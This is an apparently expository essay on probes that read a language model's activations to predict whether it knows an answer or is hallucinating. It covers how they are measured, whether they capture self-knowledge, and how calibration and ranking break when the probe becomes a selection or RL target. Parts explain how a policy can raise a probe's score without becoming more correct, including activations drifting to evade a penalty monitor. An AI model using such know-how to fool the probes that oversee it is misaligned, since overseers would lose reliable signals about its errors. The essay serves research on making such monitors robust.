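# What happens when a self-knowledge probe becomes an optimization target

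## What a self-knowledge probe is and how its accuracy is measured

A self-knowledge probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and estimates whether the model knows an answer or is making one up. Researchers have mostly fitted and tested these probes on models that did not change. It is much less clear whether the estimate stays accurate when it is used to decide what the model does, or when the model is trained to score well on it. That depends on what the probe measures and how accuracy is defined.

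### Activations, probes and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, which each of the model's layers modifies in turn. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

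A linear probe takes one of these lists, h, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products entry by entry, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far along it h lies. To fit a probe, a researcher collects activations from questions whose outcome is known (the model got them right or wrong) and adjusts w and b until the scores match the outcomes. The model's own weights stay frozen, so the probe has no effect on what the model writes.

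Fitting a probe takes little data. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, computed w without an optimizer, by subtracting the average activation on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it answered correctly. A direction computed this way from 2,560 trivia questions predicted success as well as one computed from 48,540.

A value head does the same arithmetic but is part of the network, as an extra output that produces a single number alongside the next-token probabilities. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where such a head predicts future reward. The practical difference is that engineers who train a head often let the error signal update the rest of the model too, so the activations change in ways that reduce the head's error. Papers use "probe" for both arrangements, but the distinction matters much more when the score is a training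 target than when it is a one-off measurement.

Much of the pressure on probes comes from reinforcement learning. In this form of training a model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and an update to the weights makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The language model under training is the policy. Rewards are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a policy that trains on one for long enough tends to arrive at text that scores well and is bad. The standard brake is a KL penalty, which turns the objective into

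E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when both models assign the same probability to every answer, and β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty applies only to outputs, so activations can in principle change a lot without increasing it, as long as the text does not.

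### Ranking and calibration

A probe can put cases in the right order and still attach the wrong numbers to them, so ranking and calibration need separate measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case (say, a question the model gets right) than to a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order leaves it unchanged.

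A probe is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases it scores 0.7 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting predictions into bins by score, usually ten, and averaging the absolute difference between the mean score and the share correct in each bin. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probe separates correct cases from incorrect ones. It is the mean of (p − c)², where p is the probe's score and c is 1 for a correct case and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

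Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. A probe gives 0.95 to each of the five right answers and 0.85 to each of the five wrong ones. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the probe is badly calibrated, since none of the answers scored 0.85 is right. With one bin for each score, the calibration error is (0.05 + 0.85)/2 = 0.45. The Brier score is (0.0025 + 0.7225)/2 = 0.3625, which is worse than the 0.25 a probe would get by giving every answer 0.5. That constant probe would be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but its scores couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

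Whether the miscalibration matters depends on how the scores are used. It doesn't affect someone who wants the five most trustworthy answers and takes the five with the highest scores. But a system that answers whenever the score exceeds 0.5 will give all five wrong answers, which a cutoff of 0.9 would have excluded.

A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested P(True), the probability a language model gives to "yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct. On database queries written by Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.891 and a calibration error of 0.352. A model fine-tuned on Llama's record of right and wrong queries had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.901, and a much lower calibration error, 0.028.

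Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report a starker case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It said yes in all 1,200 trials, though the conclusion was invalid in half of them. Yet the gap between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The whole distribution sat 4.6 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the cutoff, and one fitted offset raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the distribution to the cutoff and largely keeping the order. An offset fitted to one phrasing of the prompt carried over only partly to others. So a small change of wording can make a cutoff wrong without any optimization, and someone watching AUROC alone would see little sign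 of it.

### P(IK): predicting success before the answer

The best-known self-knowledge probe comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Before a model answers a question, the probe estimates P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

Training ran as follows. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, meaning straight from the model's own probabilities. They marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". They then added a value head and trained it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, at the last token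 of the question only. For the question above, the average loss at a prediction p is

−(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 2/3. Many hard labels therefore act as one soft label, and the best the head can do is output the model's true success rate. The researchers finetuned the entire model along with the head, so this is not a probe on frozen activations in the strict sense.

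The probe's target is the model's success rate on a question, and a high success rate doesn't always mean that the model "knows" the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model that is asked to name a composite integer up to 100. If it picks numbers in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was very well calibrated on held-out TriviaQA questions, but results on other tasks were mixed. The table shows these results for a head trained only on trivia and for one trained on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

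| Test set | AUROC, trivia-trained | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia-trained | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On LAMBADA the trivia-trained head failed in both respects. It gave uniformly low scores to passages the model could often complete, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than a constant 0.5 would earn. Arithmetic is the more instructive row. The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, yet its Brier score was worse, because the numbers were off even though the order was good. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. On GSM8K,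 broader training improved calibration but turned a mostly underconfident head into an overconfident one. (The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, since the model failed most of those problems and a low score was nearly always safe.)

P(IK) also responded to material in the prompt, though the training questions came without any. The score was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones. For GSM8K problems, longer hints generally raised the score, while hints from a different problem lowered it. Hints with faulty reasoning also raised it, but less than good hints did. The head seems to have learned to detect something like whether the means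 to answer are present, which is broader than a lookup of stored facts and easier to mislead.

### Hallucination probes: scoring text already written

P(IK) gives one number per question, but a long answer can mix true and invented statements. For such answers, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

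Producing the labels was the hard part. Obeso and colleagues prompted models for long, detailed answers on medicine, law, biography and scientific citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer (names, dates, places, references), searched the web for evidence, and marked each one as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated and gave each token its entity's label.

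They checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with the labeling model on 84% of 50 entities, though the small sample leaves an uncertainty of roughly ten points either way. They also inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed. A probe fitted to these labels also learns the labeling model's mistakes, and the scores below measure agreement with those labels, which are sometimes wrong.

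The linear probe applies the formula given earlier at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. The loss combines a term for each token with a term for the highest-scoring token in each entity, because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". At test time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The comparison methods measure the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures the spread of its next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings across several sampled answers, regardless of wording. The table gives AUROC.

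| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: linear probe | entropy | semantic entropy | Llama-3.3-70B: linear probe | entropy | semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long, medical) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.647 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.948 | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.793 |

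The probe has a large advantage on long answers. For the smaller model, however, plain entropy does slightly better on short trivia answers, and semantic entropy does slightly better on mathematics. The MATH result is still surprising, because the probes were trained on entities and MATH has almost none.

A probe with an AUROC near 0.87 can still miss many hallucinations. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probes caught 59% of hallucinated ones on LongFact for the smaller model and 65% for the larger. Obeso and colleagues detected more by training probes together with adapters to the model's weights. They also tried using the probes' scores to make a model abstain.

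### Self-knowledge, difficulty or surface cues

A probe's score can predict whether a model will be right without measuring anything specific to that model. Some questions are too hard for almost every model, so a probe that detects hard questions will appear to measure self-knowledge on a benchmark. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of the two got right (650 for A and 826 for B). Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on the questions only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Both differences are in the direction expected from self-knowledge, and they are about 0.06.

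They also swapped the training labels between models A and B. For predicting model A's successes, starting training from A or from B gave the same AUROC, 0.863. For model B's successes, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. Starting from the other model therefore worked almost as well as starting from the model being predicted, so most of what P(IK) learned must be something that A and B share.

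Later work at larger scale first seemed to remove even that small advantage. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, reached 78.2% on the same task.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this null result. Language models have the same outcome, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on an outside model's activations may therefore be detecting whether that model will succeed, which usually matches whether the other model will. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the full data and scored them only on questions where the two models' outcomes differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations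 then predicted its success consistently better than outside models' activations did. This advantage held even when the outside models included one with 32 billion parameters, but it was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when averaged over layers. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with a signal from memory retrieval. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one of the two datasets the outside models' activations usually did better.

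A probe can partly predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from the question's wording alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave the questions to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier scored close to 0.70 on most datasets and 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of factual queries. They traced the effect to several causes: Llama was better in some domains than in others, yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck, and some datasets list only one of several correct answers, which makes whole categories of question look like failures.

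When Seo and colleagues split ParaRel so that the test domains never appeared in training, the small encoder fell from 0.826 to 0.576. A probe on Llama's own hidden states fell too, from 0.888 to 0.703. The headline score had been inflated, but the probe's lead over the encoder doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13. (AUROC values do not strictly add and subtract, so this is a rough index.)

Cencerrado and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different design. They trained their correctness direction and a classifier on OpenAI text embeddings, both on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the text classifier scored higher for five of six models. On questions about cities and about famous people's birth years, the internal direction scored higher for all six; for Llama-3.3-70B on cities, the scores were 0.880 and 0.672. So the activations contain something that transfers to these new topics better than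 the wording of the questions does. I would not call it self-knowledge on this evidence alone, because it could be how famous a city is, which would transfer just as well and would be present in any large model's activations. Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them relied on cues peculiar to one dataset. On GSM8K, the TriviaQA direction was close to useless, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60.

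*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from student results. Linear probes recovered the human rating better than the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the rating and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. A baseline that counted words did worse on both, at 0.72 to 0.74 and 0.25 to 0.47. The linear probe's predictions of success also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but cut the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because the probe reads activations before the reasoning begins and so misses what the reasoning adds, although a nonlinear probe recovered much of the loss.

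Weaker baselines than these don't settle whether a probe detects more than task difficulty. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe scores 0.881 against 0.657 for prompt length, but length is only one of many things that make a programming task hard.

The cleanest way to rule out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's accuracy is to compare answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled several answers to each logic question from a 2.6-billion-parameter model and applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared. Between a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty cannot explain. But the test used only 73 pairs from one task and one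 small model. The probe had found a real sign that an attempt was going wrong, but a language model fine-tuned on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means that much of this sign was already present in the text.

The same worry applies to hallucination probes, which see finished text. Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, then compared probes on the models' hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818, because the model's failures were mostly fragments and half-finished sentences. Grading answers by keyword overlap made the problem worse, because the probes seemed to detect correctness when the grades themselves depended partly on surface wording. The artefact from fragments is unlikely in Obeso and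 colleagues' study, where the long answers are not fragments. However, in their own transfer test, probes trained on one model detected hallucinations in other models' text almost as well as in that model's own, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The probes therefore mostly detect a mismatch between a text and a competent reader's knowledge, largely regardless of who wrote the text.

A probe that picks up something internal may be detecting recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted a model's false answers by whether they depended on the subject of the question. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. Some false answers barely changed, because the model had no information about the person and had produced a plausible city. Others changed as much as correct answers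 do. An example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", which draws on a strong association between the two names. On Llama-3-8B, detection methods caught the errors that didn't depend on the subject with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors built from real associations, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. These errors made up 1% of answers about the most obscure subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular ones, so the probe is weakest on the subjects people probably ask about most.

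## The different ways a probe can come under pressure

In most of the experiments described so far, nothing depended on the probe's score. Once something depends on it, errors that were rare or harmless can become common. How this happens depends on what people use the score for.

### Four uses of a score

A probe is under the least pressure when engineers only read its scores. They log a score beside each answer, which does not change what the model writes. The score may be wrong, but logging it does not make errors more frequent.

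A probe comes under more pressure when its score controls behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. A system might withhold answers that score below a cutoff or run a web search when the score is low. It might also use best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A given text still produces the same activations because the weights haven't changed, but the score now affects which texts reach the user.

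The pressure increases further when the probe's score is used as all or part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Training changes the policy's weights, so the policy writes different texts, and even the same text may produce different activations.

A probe comes under the most pressure when training differentiates through it. The training software computes how each of the policy's weights affects the probe's score through the activations, then adjusts the weights to raise that score. The policy can then get a better score for exactly the same text.

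Pressure also varies among probes put to the same use. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares several ways of connecting a monitor to reinforcement learning. The mildest drops flagged answers from the training data. A stronger one subtracts a fixed penalty from their reward. The strongest subtracts a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which gives the policy the most information about what the monitor responds to.

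Even when the weights are fixed, the texts can change because people can change the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate given by an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt until a probe's scores improve puts similar pressure on the probe.

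### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A report that training "broke" a probe could mean that the probe now ranks answers less well. It could also mean that the probe still ranks them well but its scores no longer match the observed frequencies, or that the model has stopped encoding the quantity the probe was trained to read. Fitting an offset can restore calibration, and a new probe can restore a lost ranking, but if the information is gone, no probe on those activations will help.

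All the tests need correctness labels from a source other than the probe, such as reference answers or human checks. Without them, a researcher can't interpret a rise in the probe's average score from 0.5 to 0.6, because the model may have become more accurate. The researcher can use the labels to measure the AUROC and calibration of the fixed probe (the one fitted before training), and then to fit a new probe of the same kind on the trained model's activations.

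| Fixed probe: ranking | Fixed probe: calibration | Refitted probe: ranking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Good | The scores have shifted, and a new offset or scale may repair them |
| Poor | Usually poor | Good | The information is still there, but the old direction no longer picks it up |
| Poor | Usually poor | Poor | A linear probe cannot find the information at that layer |

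The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to classify birds while erasing linear information about the background (land or water) at one intermediate layer. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers, so the model still encoded the background in a form that linear probes couldn't read at the erased layer. Fel and colleagues recommend trying the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a probe at another layer, in that order. They also list a separate model that reads the text, but its success wouldn't be evidence of what the trained model encodes.

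Refitting a probe requires new labels, which the probe may have been meant to make unnecessary. Even if the refit succeeds, the new probe may rely on a different cue from the old one, such as question difficulty, so an equal AUROC does not prove that the two probes measure the same thing.

The choice of texts also affects the comparison. If the trained policy no longer attempts hard questions, the remaining answers are more alike, and AUROC can fall even though the probe scores every activation as before. Running old texts through the trained model isolates the effect of changed activations, while running new texts through the old model isolates the effect of changed writing. Wong and colleagues use the second comparison to find errors that the policy exploits through its text. They then subtract the old model's score from the trained model's score on the same text to get the part due to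 activations.

Training also changes the target of P(IK), which is the model's own success rate, so the labels for an old set of questions go out of date even if the questions don't. A hallucination probe is easier to check in this respect, because an invented date in a fixed text is still invented after training.

### When selection preserves calibration

Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Fifty follow a confident template, and 30 of those are correct. The other 50 are plain, and 20 of those are correct. A probe detects only the style and gives 0.6 to templated answers and 0.4 to plain ones. The probe is perfectly calibrated, but it separates correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60.

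Now let the system refuse everything that scores below 0.5. The 50 templated answers remain, 30 of them are correct, and the score of 0.6 is still accurate. Write C = 1 for a correct answer and S for the score. Calibration means that

P(C = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s that occurs. A cutoff removes some values of s and leaves the frequency at the others alone. (The AUROC among the remaining answers drops to 0.5, because they all have the same score. The probe has not changed.)

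Suppose instead that the model learns to write every answer in the template without becoming more knowledgeable. It still gets 50 of 100 answers right, but the probe now gives 0.6 to all of them. The Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

The two cases differ because of how style came to be linked to correctness. For example, the model might have used the template mostly on familiar questions, which it also tended to get right. Refusing plain answers then removes many unfamiliar questions, but rewriting a plain answer in the template doesn't make the question any more familiar.

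Best-of-N selection can spoil a probe's calibration even if no answer is rewritten. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions twice. On 100 questions, both answers score 0.8, and 90% of these answers are right. On the other 100, one answer scores 0.8 and is right 60% of the time, while the other scores 0.2 and is right 20% of the time. The probe is calibrated over all 400 answers, because 80% of those scoring 0.8 are right and 20% of those scoring 0.2 are right. Picking the higher-scoring answer to each question, with ties broken at random, leaves 200 answers that all score 0.8, but on average only 75% of them are right.

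| | Answers scored 0.8 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers score 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| The rival scores 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All answers scored 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Selected by best-of-2 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The score is calibrated at both 0.8 and 0.2 over all 400 answers. But best-of-2 keeps one answer per question, so it discards half of the high-scoring answers to the easier questions and none of the high-scoring answers to the harder ones. The selected answers all score 0.8 but are right only 75% of the time. That is still better than picking at random, which would be right 65% of the time.

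In this example, the rival's score carries information about the question that the answer's own score leaves out. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right on every question, the rival's score would add nothing and best-of-2 would do no harm. The template example has the same flaw, because the style distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones but not right answers from wrong ones on a given question. A score therefore stays calibrated under any selection based on scores alone if it is calibrated within each question, but it may not if it is calibrated only across a pool of questions. Researchers usually fit and test self-knowledge probes on pools, and much of what the probes detect is question difficulty.

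Training puts a score's calibration at greater risk than selection does, because training can also change the mix of texts that share a score. Calibration is guaranteed to survive every such change only if each text's score equals its true chance of being right.

### Unbiased scores and the optimizer's curse

Decision theorists call a related effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. Unbiased estimates average 5 for options that are truly worth 5, but they are calibrated only if the options they rate at 5 are worth 5 on average. Noise makes unbiased estimates miscalibrated because the options with the highest estimates rank there partly by luck.

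With normally distributed quality and error, the size of the effect has a simple formula, which Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies to best-of-N. The winner's score overstates its quality by

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N

on average. Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If λ = 0.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the overstatement is 0.40 for two candidates, 1.09 for ten and 1.77 for a hundred. With these values the winner's true quality rises above the average by the same amounts. More sampling keeps improving the answer, and the score increasingly exaggerates the improvement.

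A cutoff has a similar effect on an unbiased score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also e. The system accepts the change only if the measured gain is above zero, so the error must exceed e. Among accepted changes, the error averages about 1.53e, so the measured gain averages about +0.53e even though the true effect is still −e.

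Smith and Winkler propose replacing each raw estimate with the expected true value, given prior knowledge and the estimates. In the best-of-2 example, this means reporting 0.9 when both answers score 0.8, and 0.6 when the rival scores 0.2. The correction would leave the selected answers unchanged but make their reported scores accurate. However, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) derives a loss of calibration under best-of-N even with a noiseless verifier, so noise isn't the only possible cause of the problem.

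### The two terms of the policy gradient

When a probe supplies a reward, the calculus shows what training can change. Let θ be the policy's weights and π_θ(y) the probability that it writes text y. Let h_θ(y) be the activations that y produces in the policy, and s(h_θ(y)) the probe's score. The prompt stays fixed throughout. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · s(h_θ(y))

The weights appear twice, in the probability of the text and in the activations. The product rule therefore gives two sums:

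∇J = Σ_y s(h_θ(y)) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇s(h_θ(y))

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over texts that the policy writes:

∇J = E[s(h_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇s(h_θ(y))]

The left-hand term raises the probability of texts that score well, so call it the text term. The right-hand term changes the score of a text that the policy has already written, by changing its activations. Call that one the activation term. For the linear probe s = σ(w·h + b), the gradient inside the activation term is

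∇s = s(1 − s) · (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w

which adjusts the weights so that h moves along the probe's own direction w. Correctness does not appear anywhere in the expression, so right and wrong answers get the same treatment.

The 100 answers from earlier show the difference. Let p be the probability of using the template, and let a = log(p/(1 − p)) be a quantity that training can adjust. The text term for a is p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.4), which is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy drifts towards the template whether or not the template helps. The activation term can raise the score without changing the style. If it adds 2 to w·h for every answer, the scores rise from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the answers are the same and the same 50 are correct. The AUROC is still 0.60 because the order is unchanged, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.37.

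Standard reinforcement learning omits the activation term. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives the usual reason, that the reward does not depend directly on the parameters and so its gradient is zero. This holds for a game score or a human rating, but a score read from the policy's own activations does depend directly on the parameters, so leaving the term out is a choice. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) already covers the general case, adding the gradient of the reward to the update when the reward depends on the parameters. Fel and colleagues derive the same two terms for penalties based on probes.

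Engineers can remove the activation term in two ways. One is to detach the score, which means treating it as a constant when computing the update. The probe still reads the policy's activations, so changes in them during training can still affect the reward. The other is to have a frozen reader, a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed, read the policy's text, as *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does. The score is then s(h_θ₀(y)), where θ₀ are the copy's weights. It does not depend on the policy's weights θ, so the activation term is zero, and changes in the policy's activations can affect the reward only through the text.

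Detaching the score stops training from changing the activations directly through the probe, but training can still change them indirectly. Wong and colleagues found that a policy's activations shifted in the direction that lowered a penalty even when no gradient passed through the probe. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, which include a number game called Countdown, the original probe held up much better without that gradient than with it.

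P(IK) depends only on the question, so every answer to a given question gets the same reward, s. The text term of the gradient is then s · E[∇log π_θ(y)], which is always zero because the probabilities of all texts sum to 1. If the policy does not write the question, rewarding P(IK) with the score detached therefore does not systematically change its answers. Only the activation term could raise the reward. A hallucination probe scores the text itself, so its text term can be nonzero.

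### Overoptimization through the text alone

With a frozen reader, the policy cannot raise its reward by changing how it encodes a text, but it can still find texts that the reader scores too highly. This is enough for overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Wahi works through a case with five possible answers. The probability of each answer before training, its score and its true quality are all known, and the scores stay fixed throughout. Under the KL-penalized objective from the previous section, the best policy has a known form:

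π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β)

The two right-hand columns of the table follow from this formula, with the weaker penalty (the smaller β) in the last.

| Answer | Score | True quality | Probability before training | Probability at β = 1/6 | Probability at β = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.553 | 0.195 |
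| d | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.248 | 0.471 |
| e | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.333 |
| Average score | | | 0.300 | 0.786 | 0.923 |
| Average quality | | | 0.309 | 0.666 | 0.398 |

Before training, the score looks excellent because answers a, b and c make up 96% of what the policy writes, and the score ranks them correctly and gives them roughly the right values. Moderate pressure mostly moves probability to c, the best answer, and average quality more than doubles. Stronger pressure moves probability to d and e, where the score is badly wrong. A test on ordinary answers would barely have detected this error, since d and e together make up only 4% of them.

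Best-of-N on the same answers behaves similarly. Quality peaks at about 0.68 with eight samples, then falls towards 0.10 as N grows and answer e is chosen more often. The shape of the curve depends on where the score's errors are. In a variant where the score overrates the most common answer, both methods lower quality from the start. A score that exceeds true quality by the same constant everywhere does no damage, because the ranking stays correct. The example has no neural network and shows only what the objective favours, so a real training run might never find answer e, or might find something worse.

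The KL penalty gives some protection here. Wahi shows that if the error on each text lies within a range of width M, the average overstatement can change by at most M√(KL/2). A score between 0 and 1, compared with an outcome of 0 or 1, has errors between −1 and 1, so M = 2 and the limit is √(2·KL). This limit guarantees a change below 0.1 only if the KL divergence stays below 0.005. Moving all 100 answers in the earlier example into the template requires a KL divergence of at least log 2, or about 0.69, which puts the limit above 1, too high to rule anything out. The limit also assumes that a given text always has the same error, which is true for a frozen reader but not when the probe reads a policy whose activations are changing.

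### Types of Goodhart failure

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide such failures into four types by what breaks the link between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is a correct answer and the proxy is the probe's score.

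Regressional failure happens when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting high values of the proxy also selects large errors. This is the optimizer's curse again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are not so rare.

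In extremal failure, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Answers d and e in Wahi's example are cases of this, and so would be activations pushed far along w, beyond any used to fit the probe. Shrinkage estimated from ordinary answers does not help, because those answers contain almost no information about that region.

Causal failure requires an intervention that changes the cases, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish from selecting among existing ones. The template example is of this kind, because familiarity causes both the confident style and the correct answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel case for learned reward models. Longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long, but a policy trained on a reward that favors length can add length without adding information. The activation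 term fits a more direct variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric and leaves everything else alone, as when a teacher changes the grades.

Reinforcement learning with a frozen reader is partly selection and partly intervention. Like best-of-N, an update favours the answers to a question that score well. But it also spreads a style to questions where the model rarely used it, which can break a correlation that existed only between questions.

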